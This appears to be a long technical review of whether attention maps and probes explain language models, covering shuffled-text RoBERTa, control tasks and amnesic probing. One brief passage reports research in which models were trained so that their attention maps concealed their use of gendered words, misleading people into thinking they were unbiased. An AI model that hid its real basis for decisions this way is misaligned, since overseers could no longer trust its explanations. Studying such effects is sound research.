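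This evidence supports the claim that attention weights can identify useful words, but not the stronger claim that they faithfully show how the recurrent model reached its prediction. The IMDb adversary strengthens the worry about context, because it predicted well with weights that worsened the predictions of a model without context. Its encoder had presumably moved the relevant information to the positions it attended to.

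### Erasing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the prediction, regardless of which words the information came from. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the others and ran the last part of the model again. For example, erasing the first of the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). They used texts with five or ten possible classes and measured how often the predicted class changed.

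Erasing the hidden state with the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights were not arbitrary. But in about 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these models assigned weights to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text.

Serrano and Smith then erased hidden states one after another until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, starting with the largest weights should require few erasures. Ranking the states by how sensitive the prediction was to their attention weights, as measured by gradients, often required fewer. In every model with a context-mixing encoder, the number of texts in which the gradient order needed fewer erasures was at least 1.6 times the number in which the attention order did. A smaller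 set that changes the decision shows that the attention order did not find the smallest one, though Serrano and Smith do not treat the gradient order as the correct ranking.

The amount of context again mattered. The predicted class changed after fewer erasures when the encoder mixed in only close neighbours than when it was recurrent. With no mixing, it took even fewer erasures, and attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better.

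Serrano and Smith also cite a finding from machine translation that recurrent encoders can shift a word's information to a neighbouring position, so that attention appears to align words one place off. If something similar happened in a transformer, a head that attends to the previous position (an offset of −1) could be collecting information about the current word or the one two places back.

### Later contributions

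*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the papers that followed. Some of these undermine a requirement that both sides had accepted in 2019, that attention should agree with other measures. Neely and colleagues compared several explanation methods and found that they agreed only slightly with one another, so a low correlation between attention and one other method does not show that attention is the inaccurate one.

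Whether attention weights explain a model's output also depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues found that when a model classifies a single text, as in most of the 2019 experiments, its attention layer works much like a gate that scales each hidden state. When the model compares two texts or translates, changing the learned weights clearly harms its performance. According to Bibal and colleagues, the comparison with a gate also does not apply to self-attention, the kind that transformers use.

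Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention maps can mislead people about which words a model uses. They trained models on data in which gendered words such as pronouns predicted the answer, and penalised attention to those words. The models still used the words, but their attention maps no longer showed it, and people who looked at the maps believed the models were unbiased.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) reached a more favourable result in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They grouped together the hidden states with the largest attention weight in each text, then those with the second largest, and so on. They then estimated the mutual information between each group and the model's output, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If attention works as an explanation, groups with larger weights should have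 higher mutual information with the output.

The rank correlation depended on how the model computed its attention scores. It averaged 0.80 for additive attention, which passes the hidden states through a small network, and only 0.45 for dot-product attention, which is closest to the attention in transformers. With additive attention and a recurrent encoder, it was 0.92. When Wen and colleagues froze the hidden states and retrained the attention layer from scratch, it recovered the same ranking, so it must have learned to find the informative states.

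However, each group contains hidden states from many texts, so a high correlation does not show that the most attended state in any given text was the most informative. Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries like those of Wiegreffe and Pinter, and the correlation fell by at most 0.09. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that two models with very different weights and similar predictions can both pass the test. The test therefore doesn't help in choosing between their explanations.

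In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) replaced correlations with formulas. They studied a transformer-like classifier with one attention layer, no feed-forward network and no direct path around the attention heads. For a single head, the gradient for token t has the form

gradient = αₜ × (effect through the value vector + effect through the attention weights)

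The second effect arises because changing a token also changes its key, and therefore how the head divides its attention. Since αₜ multiplies both effects, attention and gradients should be somewhat correlated in such a model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold with more layers.

They also derived what LIME, a widely used explanation method, would report. LIME removes random sets of words from a text, records the model's outputs and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per word. For long texts in which no word is repeated, the coefficient of word t is approximately

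1.5 × (αₜuₜ − α′ₜu′ₜ)

Here uₜ is what the word's value vector would add to the output at a weight of 1. The quantities with a prime are the corresponding ones for the marker that LIME puts in place of a removed word. If the marker adds nothing (u′ = 0), a word with a weight of 0.6 and u = −1 gets a coefficient of −0.9, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and u = 4 gets 0.6. The first word's attention weight is six times the second's, but the weights don't show that the first word counts against the predicted class and the second counts in favour of it. If u is 0, the word has no influence through its value vector, whatever its weight.

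Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful information than attention weights alone. For their model, this follows from the formulas, because both methods include the output layer and the weights do not. This advantage doesn't make either method a reliable standard. LIME's result, for instance, depends on which marker replaces the removed words.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) has a similar title to the 2019 papers but is less relevant than it sounds, because it did not test attention weights. In the study, 180 people received different explanations of an image classifier's decisions about birds. Some saw highlighted regions of the image, produced by methods such as LIME and gradients, the same kinds of method that other researchers had used as a standard for judging attention. These people predicted the classifier's successes and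 failures no better than people who saw no explanation. They rated the highlighting between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for explanations based on concepts or on changes to the image. The study shows that highlighting may not help people, whatever its source.

Neither side has won the dispute. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes it as ongoing, and the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as unlikely to be resolved soon. This is partly because the two sides agree on more than the titles of their 2019 papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that adversarial weights exist and should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, while Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

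### What carries over to positional heads

The dispute is about why a model made a particular prediction, whereas an entry in a catalogue of heads describes where a head's attention goes. The entry "Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 gives most of its attention to the previous token" is true if the head's weights follow that pattern on a suitable range of texts. It would still be true if the weights correlated poorly with gradients, because gradients measure what affects the output. It would also still be true if a different set of weights gave the same output, because the head did not compute those weights.

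The objections apply to the further claim that GPT-2 predicts the next word well because this head attends to the previous token. The attention map alone doesn't support that claim about the output. Replacing the head's attention weights might not change the output, its value vectors might contribute little that affects the prediction, or other heads might provide the same information.

Bibal and colleagues draw a related distinction between local explanations of single decisions and global explanations of a model's overall behaviour. They count the work of Clark and colleagues and of Vig and Belinkov as evidence that attention can explain globally how models handle grammar. This claim is too strong, because the GPT-2 head that agreed best with grammar was head 11 in layer 4, a previous-token head. The average over many sentences described the head correctly but didn't show that the model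 used it for grammar.

The 2019 results are also a poor guide to how much positional heads matter in transformers, because word order enters recurrent classifiers and transformers at different points. In a recurrent classifier, the encoder records word order before the attention layer. Shuffling the attention weights leaves that record intact, which may be one reason the predictions changed so little. In a transformer with RoPE, the rotation works only through the attention weights, so shuffling the weights of a previous-token head would destroy that head's information about which token came before. However, a single head could matter much less than the attention layer in the 2019 classifiers, because everything had to pass through that layer, while a transformer has hundreds of heads and a direct path around them.

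The tasks also differ. Most of the classifiers chose between two classes, and many words in a film review suggest the same class. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and Serrano and Smith note that almost any change might alter its choice. They suggest that researchers would need a finer measure than whether the top answer changes. More recently, researchers have intervened directly on current models, including in a 2026 test that shifts attention in language models.

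Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained a model from different random initializations, a test that is also useful for descriptions of attention heads. Catalogues of heads usually describe a single trained copy of a model. Retraining it would show whether a previous-token head in a certain layer is typical of the design or specific to one run.

Even if an attention pattern reappears in every run, the task may not depend on word order. Lopardo and colleagues cite Cui and colleagues (2024), who studied a small transformer that learns to count how often each token occurs in a sequence. Token order doesn't affect the counts, but Cui and colleagues found two distinct solutions, one in which attention depends on what the tokens are and one in which it is largely independent of them and so must rely on position.

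## Probes and attention maps in models trained on shuffled text

Standard tests of language understanding can depend less on word order than they seem to. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on text in which the words of every sentence were randomly reordered so that none stayed in its original place. For example, "dog bites man" could only become "bites man dog" or "man dog bites". RoBERTa is an encoder much like BERT that learns a vector for each position and trains by filling in blanked-out words.

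They compared this shuffled model with one trained on natural text and with several others. One was trained on shuffled sentences in which groups of up to four words stayed together. Another was trained on natural text but had no position vectors. A third was trained only on random text, made by drawing words from the whole corpus according to their frequency. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on each task, using ordinary sentences. The table shows accuracy in percent on three of the tasks.

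| Pretraining | Duplicate questions (QQP) | Inference (MNLI) | Paraphrases with swapped words (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 91.3 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled groups of four words | 91.4 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled words | 91.0 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Natural order, no positions | 87.8 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| Random text | 85.6 | 71.9 | 58.6 |

Across all the tasks scored by accuracy, the model trained on shuffled text averaged only 3.3 points below the one trained on natural text. The PAWS result is the most surprising, because PAWS sentence pairs share most of their words and often differ in order.

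Fine-tuning explains much of this. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences as well and tested on ordinary ones, accuracy on PAWS fell to 72.0% for the natural model and 73.3% for the shuffled model. Both models had evidently learned most of what they needed to know about word order for PAWS from the task's examples. On MNLI, the same change lowered each model's accuracy by only about three points, so that task needs little word order information. High scores after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence of what order information a model had beforehand.

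It is harder to explain why a model trained on shuffled text with positions did so much better than one trained on natural text without them. Part of the reason is that positions help identify which words belong to the same sentence, even when their order is shuffled. RoBERTa processes up to 512 tokens at a time, usually several sentences, and can't separate those sentences without positions. When the researchers shuffled words across the whole 512-token stretch instead of within sentences, accuracy on MNLI fell from 82.6% to 77.6%, still far above the 63.4% of the model without positions.

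The rest of the gap may arise because fine-tuning can apparently teach ordinary word order to a model that already uses positions, but can't easily teach a model to use positions from scratch. Ravishankar and colleagues (the conference version of their paper lists Abdou first) gave the model without positions random position vectors just before fine-tuning. They saw no improvement on four of five tasks, and on the fifth, MNLI, adding plain random noise also raised the score slightly.

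### Which word comes first

To find out what order information the models had before fine-tuning, Ravishankar and colleagues trained two probes on the vectors from RoBERTa's last layer. They fed the models ordinary English sentences of up to 30 tokens. One probe, a logistic regression, took the vectors of two words from a sentence and predicted which word came first. They trained it on 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples and averaged three runs. The other, a linear regression, predicted a word's position from its vector. Its training and test data shared no words, so it could not succeed just by memorising that "the" tends to come early.

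| Model | Which word is first, 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples | Position of a word (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 81.5% | 81.7% | 80.4% | 0.68 |
| Shuffled words | 66.0% | 65.0% | 71.8% | 0.60 |
| Natural order, no positions | 50.4% | 53.4% | 50.2% | 0.03 |

R² is the share of the variation in position that the regression accounts for. Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that the shuffled model contains substantial information about the original word order, and that it does not seem to matter whether the position vectors come from natural or shuffled text. The second claim is too strong for the word-pair probe, where the shuffled model scored 9 to 17 points lower. Their phrase "almost perfect extrapolation to unseen positions" also overstates the result, which was 65% to 72% when guessing gives 50%.

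The larger problem is that the probes may have been reading only each word's position in the sentence. The direct path can carry RoBERTa's position vectors up to the last layer, as in BERT. Given "dog bites man", the regression may recover from the vector for "dog" that the word came first. It would do this equally well if the model had no information about whether "dog" normally comes before "bites".

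The word-pair probe needs nothing more than two such readings. If positions and readings roughly follow a normal distribution, and one compares two readings with independent errors, the chance of putting the words in the right order is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√R²) / π

An R² of 0.68 gives 81%, the same as the natural model's score. An R² of 0.60 gives 78%, which is higher than the shuffled model's score. The calculation is rough because positions within sentences aren't normally distributed, but the word-pair results can be explained without an additional source of information.

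The model without positions is a weak control. It receives the words without their order, so a probe can only guess from the kinds of words involved. Its low scores confirm that the signal comes from the position vectors, which was already certain. An untrained RoBERTa with position vectors would have been a more useful control, because it would show how much the probes can recover when the model has learned nothing. It would also help to give the model trained on shuffled text an input like "man dog bites" and train the probe to recover the original order. If the vectors contained only the input positions, the probe would have little information about that order.

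Sinha and colleagues had already run a probe that comes closer to testing for natural order. It had to distinguish ordinary sentences from sentences with two neighbouring words swapped. Positions alone don't help, because the altered sentence has the same positions as the original. The probe was right 81.8% of the time for the natural model and 75.4% for a model trained on shuffled word pairs, but only 58.4% for the model trained on shuffled single words. It was right 57.4% of the time for the random-text model, which was trained on no real sentences.

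The researchers also tested the models without a probe. In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", they blanked out the verb and checked whether the model gave "are" a higher probability than "is". Word order helps identify "keys" as the subject. On Wikipedia sentences with another noun between subject and verb, the natural model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled model 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The shuffled model did better on a set of constructed sentence pairs (70.7%, compared with 88.1% for the natural model). On a third set, where the researchers had replaced words with random ones of the same type, the two models scored about the same, but the results varied greatly between runs. Natural sentences are also unfamiliar input for a shuffled model, which could lower its scores even if it had information about word order.

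### Where a shuffled model could find order

Ravishankar and colleagues looked for ways in which some word order could have survived the shuffling. Their main explanation is that RoBERTa splits many words into smaller pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before splitting them, which kept each word's pieces together and in order. Suppose the pieces of "unhappily" are "un", "happi" and "ly". If "she smiled unhappily" becomes "unhappily she smiled", the model receives "un happi ly she smiled". When training blanks out "happi", its two neighbours are the best clues, so heads that attend to offsets −1 and +1 help with the prediction.

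To test this, Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models with one attention head per layer on 100,000 sentences, shuffling either whole words or word pieces. They calculated the correlation between every pair of position vectors in each model. In a model that has learned distances, nearby positions have similar vectors, and how similar two vectors are depends on the distance between their positions rather than on where those positions are in the sequence. The full-size shuffled models showed this pattern, with regular bands of stronger and weaker correlation. The small model trained on shuffled words also had these bands. The one trained on shuffled pieces did not, although its correlations still changed from positive to negative with distance.

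These small models had a vocabulary of 5,000 pieces, about a tenth of RoBERTa's, so they split more words. The order of pieces therefore probably contributes less in the full-size models. More importantly, this is the order of pieces within words, and a model can learn that "happi" follows "un" without learning whether subjects come before verbs.

Chance also preserves some word order, because a shuffle sometimes leaves two neighbouring words together. In a completely random shuffle of n words, each of the n − 1 neighbouring pairs has a 1/n chance of staying together in its original order. On average (n − 1)/n pairs survive, or about one per sentence whatever its length, which is a larger share of a short sentence than of a 25-word one. Under the rule that no word may keep its place, a three-word sentence always keeps one pair. "Dog bites man" can only become "man dog bites", which preserves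 "dog bites", or "bites man dog", which preserves "bites man". Unlike the pieces of words, these pairs contain natural word order, and Ravishankar and colleagues note that they strengthen the association between words that were originally adjacent.

The third source is sentence length. Some words are more common in short sentences, like "thank" in "thank you", so a word can be a clue to how far away the end of the sentence is. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with two more small models. They trained one on sentences of the original lengths filled with words from anywhere in the corpus, and its position vectors showed no correlations. For the other, they split the vocabulary in half, then took 80% of the words in short sentences from one half and 80% of the words in long sentences from the other. This model's position vectors did show correlations, so a link between words and sentence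 length was enough to produce them.

Ravishankar and colleagues take this to show how a model can learn some order information even from shuffled pieces. But they sampled the words in this experiment at random, so the text had no original order. If the model's position vectors still acquired a regular structure, then such structure in another model is not evidence that the other model retains the natural order of words.

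Ravishankar and colleagues do not discuss another possible source, the random seed used for shuffling. Sinha and colleagues had set the same seed for every sentence, so sentences with the same number of words could all have been rearranged in the same way. A model could in principle learn that rearrangement and undo it. When Sinha and colleagues trained another model with varied seeds, it scored about the same as the original on most tasks (82.9% on MNLI, compared with 82.6%), and they concluded that the original model had not learned to restore the order. This suggests that the fixed seed had little effect on the task scores, but they did not compare the two models on the probes that Ravishankar and colleagues later used.

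Ravishankar and colleagues word their claim in two ways. In the abstract on the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the conference's papers, they write that shuffled models retain "a notion of word order information". In the paper itself, they write of "information pertaining to the original, naturalistic word order". Their probes and position vectors support the abstract's weaker claim.

### What the attention maps add

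To corroborate the probes, Ravishankar and colleagues plotted histograms of the offset each token attended to most. The plots cover layers 1, 2, 7, 8, 11 and 12 of the full-size shuffled model, the full-size model without positions, and two of the small models. The shuffled model tended to attend to neighbouring tokens even in the first layer, while the offsets in the model without positions were spread more evenly.

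A histogram of largest weights doesn't show how much more weight each top-ranked neighbour received than the other tokens. Ravishankar and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and promise more detailed plots of the attention distributions in the appendix, but neither the conference paper nor the preprint includes them. The appendix shows correlations between position vectors, the lengths of grammatical links in a corpus, and the accuracy of a parsing probe.

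The comparison also has no statistical test and no measure of how much the histograms vary between sentences or training runs. In the full-size models, each curve combines the twelve heads of a layer, so a single perfect previous-token head would contribute at most about 8% of the counts. A layer with a few sharp positional heads could therefore produce a similar curve to a layer with a weak positional preference in every head.

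Even with better statistics, the contrast between the two full-size models would be hard to interpret, because it largely follows from their architecture. In an encoder without position information, no head can prefer a token because it is at offset −1. If the most-attended token is equally likely to be anywhere in a ten-token sentence, it falls at offset −1 in 9 out of 100 cases, because only nine tokens have a predecessor, and in one case fewer for each step further away. The histogram then slopes gently away from the centre. It can peak at the neighbours only because related words often stand next to each other in natural English. The model without positions is therefore a rough baseline for how much attention to neighbours the words alone can produce, but a poor one, because it was worse at predicting blanked-out words than any of the other models.

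The plots don't include the natural model, which would have made a more informative comparison. The two small models make a better pair, because both have positions and they differ only in whether the training text kept the pieces of words together. Ravishankar and colleagues report a very similar difference between these two, with the model trained on shuffled words attending more to neighbours in the early layers. This supports their explanation that word pieces taught the model to attend to neighbours, and it makes the pattern weaker evidence about word order.

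Suppose a head in the shuffled model always attends to the previous token. At "bites", it attends to "dog" in "dog bites man" and to "man" in "man bites dog". The head uses position, and later layers receive different information in the two cases. But it would also attend to the previous token in "man dog bites", and its map doesn't indicate which of these sequences is normal English. The histograms show that the shuffled model uses position to direct attention, which the probes could not show, but not that it has learned the natural order.

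### Links between distant words

Sinha and colleagues had also trained probes to recover grammatical structure from the models' vectors. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, such as "dog" to "bites". Using a small neural network as the probe, they recovered 80.4% of the links for the natural model and 69.3% for the shuffled one. The random-text model scored higher than the shuffled one, at 74.2%, but the scores varied enough between runs that the difference could be noise.

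Ravishankar and colleagues suspected that distance mattered, so they repeated the test with a simpler probe and sorted the links by how many positions they span. The gap between the model without positions and the natural model grew almost steadily with distance. The shuffled model came closest to the natural one on links between adjacent words, which the researchers attribute to its bias toward neighbours.

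This is consistent with the attention maps but ambiguous in the same way. Adjacent words in English are often grammatically related, so a probe trained on natural sentences can learn to link neighbours if the vectors encode which words are adjacent. The probe would then be combining word positions from the model with knowledge of English from its own training. The random-text model's result suggests that a probe can recover much of the grammar this way, because that model's training text contained no grammatical links between words, except within names that the researchers kept whole.

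### Tasks where shuffling was costly

Sinha and colleagues' tasks had not settled whether a model trained on shuffled text lacks anything that matters, so Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on harder tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent except where it gives F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found.

| Task | Natural order | Shuffled words | No positions | Random text |
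|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comprehension (ReCoRD), F1 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
| Pronoun-style puzzles (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| Original pronoun puzzles (WSC) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| Questions on a paragraph (MultiRC), F1 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
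| MultiRC, all answers to a question correct | 21.9 | 15.0 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%, the model trained on natural text scored 12.9 points above chance and the model trained on shuffled text only 5.7. On the original puzzles, the shuffled model did no better than the models that had no positions or no real sentences. One of these puzzles is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, which English shows through word order.

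Ravishankar and colleagues describe the loss on COPA and MultiRC as minimal, at 1.75 points on average, but this depends on how they scored MultiRC. If a question counts only when the model labels every answer to it correctly, the shuffled model lost almost a third of its score.

They also point out that WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from word associations alone. This makes word order a likely reason for the large losses. It may not be the only one, because a model trained on scrambled text is worse at predicting words in general and may also have learned less about the world. Still, fine-tuning on ordinary sentences nearly made up the difference on PAWS but did not on these tasks. The scores are the paper's best evidence that natural order matters in pretraining, but they don't support the other half of its title, that shuffled language models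 "know it".

### Behavioural tests from 2026

More recent tests scramble the input of trained models instead of their training data. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, in five languages. They blanked out one content word, such as a noun or verb, in each of about 300 sentences per language, rearranged the sentence and checked whether the model still predicted the missing word exactly. In one condition, they shuffled only the content words. In another, they swapped words with words that grammatically depend on them. The table shows XLM-R's accuracy in percent.

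| Language | Original order | Content words shuffled | Linked words swapped | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.3 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| German | 33.8 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 33.8 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 29.3 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |

Shuffling all the words almost eliminated XLM-R's correct predictions, even when any of its top five guesses could count. The effect was just as severe in Russian, where word endings mark who does what to whom and speakers can vary the order more freely. By contrast, Han and Ji found a mild effect when they moved tokens by up to five places in a Llama model's input. Their model had to answer questions about a long text, whereas XLM-R had to supply one exact word.

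Feldman and colleagues caution that scrambling a sentence makes it ill-formed as well as removing information about word order. That probably explains some of the drop. The scrambled words still help narrow down the missing one, so a model that had lost only the order should do better than 0.6%. The RoBERTa trained on shuffled text would make a good control, because scrambled sentences match its training data.

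The differences between the milder conditions are also hard to interpret because each condition moved a different share of the tokens. In the English sentences, swapping linked words moved 46% of the tokens, while shuffling content words moved only 16%. In German, the swaps moved 34%. Feldman and colleagues attribute the smaller loss from swaps in German to word endings and function words, but the smaller share of displaced tokens may explain part of it.

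*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a model can restore the normal order, which neither scrambled input nor the position probes do. Because a scrambled sentence often has several acceptable solutions, its benchmark, OrderProbe, uses 3,543 fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with a single conventional order. The researchers presented each expression in all 23 wrong orders to twelve language models, which had to give the correct expression and explain its meaning.

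When the models answered directly, the best one, Qwen-3-14B, restored 31.1% of the expressions, while human participants restored 46.5% to 88.6%, depending on the script. The models often explained the meaning correctly but got the order wrong. They averaged 25.2% for simplified Chinese and 5.7% for Korean, whose written syllables carry less meaning on their own than Chinese characters do.

Scores on the test depend on whether a model has learned the expression as well as on how it handles order, and the models did better on common expressions. DeepSeek-V3.2 restored 20.1% when it answered directly and 62.2% when it wrote out its reasoning first, so a low score on direct answers doesn't mean that the model lacks the information. Kang and colleagues ran the commercial models between October 2025 and January 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

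## How to weigh attention maps against probes

Ravishankar and colleagues counted their attention maps as support for what their probes had found in shuffled RoBERTa. A second method supports a claim only to the extent that its result would have been different if the claim were false. A probe can learn the task from its own training examples or detect information that the model never uses, and neither problem affects an attention map. But some things, such as position embeddings, can produce a positive result with both methods.

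### What a probe can learn by itself

Suppose a probe labels "dog" as a noun. If "dog" was a noun in all its training examples, the probe only has to identify the word from its vector and output the label it learned for that word. Its accuracy would then reflect memorised labels, whether or not the vectors contain any grammatical information.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise labels. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be an adverb. No rule connects the words with these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

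| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at parts of speech, but the largest one could have got most of its score by memorising words.

Selectivity also matters for claims about which layer of a model represents a property. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises. A difference of about a point in accuracy between layers is therefore weak evidence of where the model represents a property.

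*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks don't measure the probe alone, because the model's vectors may help with the random labels too. Its own method, which replaces the classifier with a prompt, reached 74.5% on random labels, although another test in the paper indicated that this method learned the least by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how briefly one can encode the labels using the vectors, which gives a worse score to probes that need a lot of training or a complicated rule.

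For word order, random labels per word are also the wrong control, because the likely shortcut is position. English subjects tend to come early, so a probe for subjects can do fairly well using position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem in vectors from models' written reasoning, with a control that would suit word order. This control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps the link between labels and position but removes any other link between labels and vectors. If a subject probe scored 85% on the real labels and 78% on the shuffled ones (invented numbers), only seven points would depend on anything besides position.

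### Information the model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether BERT uses it, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties from BERT's final vectors and checked whether the model could still predict words.

They started by training a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads the property along a direction w of length 1, this removes it from a vector h:

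h′ = h − (h · w) w

Removing the direction w = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) gives (0, 4). Other directions may contain the same information, so they trained a new probe on the altered vectors, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracies in percent. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, which limits how many directions one can remove.

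| Property | Probe | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
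| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes could easily detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not harm the model's predictions. Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech harmed them far more than removing random directions did. The result for grammatical relations is nearly useless because removing 738 random directions also ruined the predictions.

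Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.085) with the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use a property at the point where a probe can read it. BERT may still use phrase boundaries earlier, since the removal came after the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed them.

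Removal can also take out too much information or too little. Elazar and colleagues note that a word's position is correlated with its grammatical function, so removing one may remove some of the other. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that two newer removal methods passed control tests that the original method failed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers removed the directions that indicate which language a text is in. The old probe's accuracy fell, in places almost to chance, but a newly trained probe was still nearly perfectly accurate, so most of the information was still there. Anyone who reports a removal should therefore train a new probe afterwards.

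Word order that can be read from a model's activations sometimes does affect its output. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes a subspace that encodes the order in which a text introduces entities, and changing activations in that subspace can swap the model's answer. The number of directions involved does not indicate how important they are. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found that removing two dimensions destroyed 82% to 96% of six models' ability to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token.

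Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared probes and attention maps in the same small models and checked both by intervention. The models had two layers with one head each and learned sequences of brackets such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the last one still open. Probes could decode how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing the directions the probes used barely affected the models' accuracy. In the second layer's attention map, each closing bracket gave at least 98% of its attention to its matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one.

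In these models, the attention map was the better guide to what the output depended on, though the blocking was needed to establish this. Further interventions indicated that the nesting information helps compute the attention weights, so calling it "not used" would be too strong. The task also suits attention maps unusually well, because each answer depends on finding a single earlier token. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a similar gap for probes in a 7-billion-parameter model, where a property was readable throughout the layers but interventions on it had an effect in only a few.

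### What happens at BERT's fourth layer

In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) used probes and attention weights to study the same BERT model and found something at layer 4 with both. The two results may not corroborate each other.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify the token at a given position in a sentence, such as the fifth, from one vector at a time. They tested the second to ninth tokens of newspaper sentences that were 10 to 30 tokens long. The probe was almost perfect in layers 1 to 3, but from layer 4 onwards its accuracy dropped sharply for later tokens. They conclude that BERT discards a significant amount of positional information between layers 3 and 4.

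That claim is stronger than the probe result supports, because the probe was linear and the information may only have become harder to read. Picking out the exact token is also a demanding test. A vector that encodes the token's position to within one or two places would often fail it, but would do well in a regression like the one that recovered much of a word's position from RoBERTa's last layer.

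For attention, Lin and colleagues used sentences such as "the cat near the dog does sleep", where the verb "does" agrees with "the cat" and "the dog" is a distractor. They added up the attention between the verb and each noun phrase, averaged it over the heads of a layer, and calculated a confusion score:

confusion = −log₂ (attention for the subject / attention for subject and distractor together)

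The score is 0 if the distractor gets nothing and 1 if the two get the same amount. The last column converts the average scores back into shares.

| Sentence | Confusion | Subject's share |
|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 | 51% |
| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 | 52% |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 | 55% |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 | 57% |

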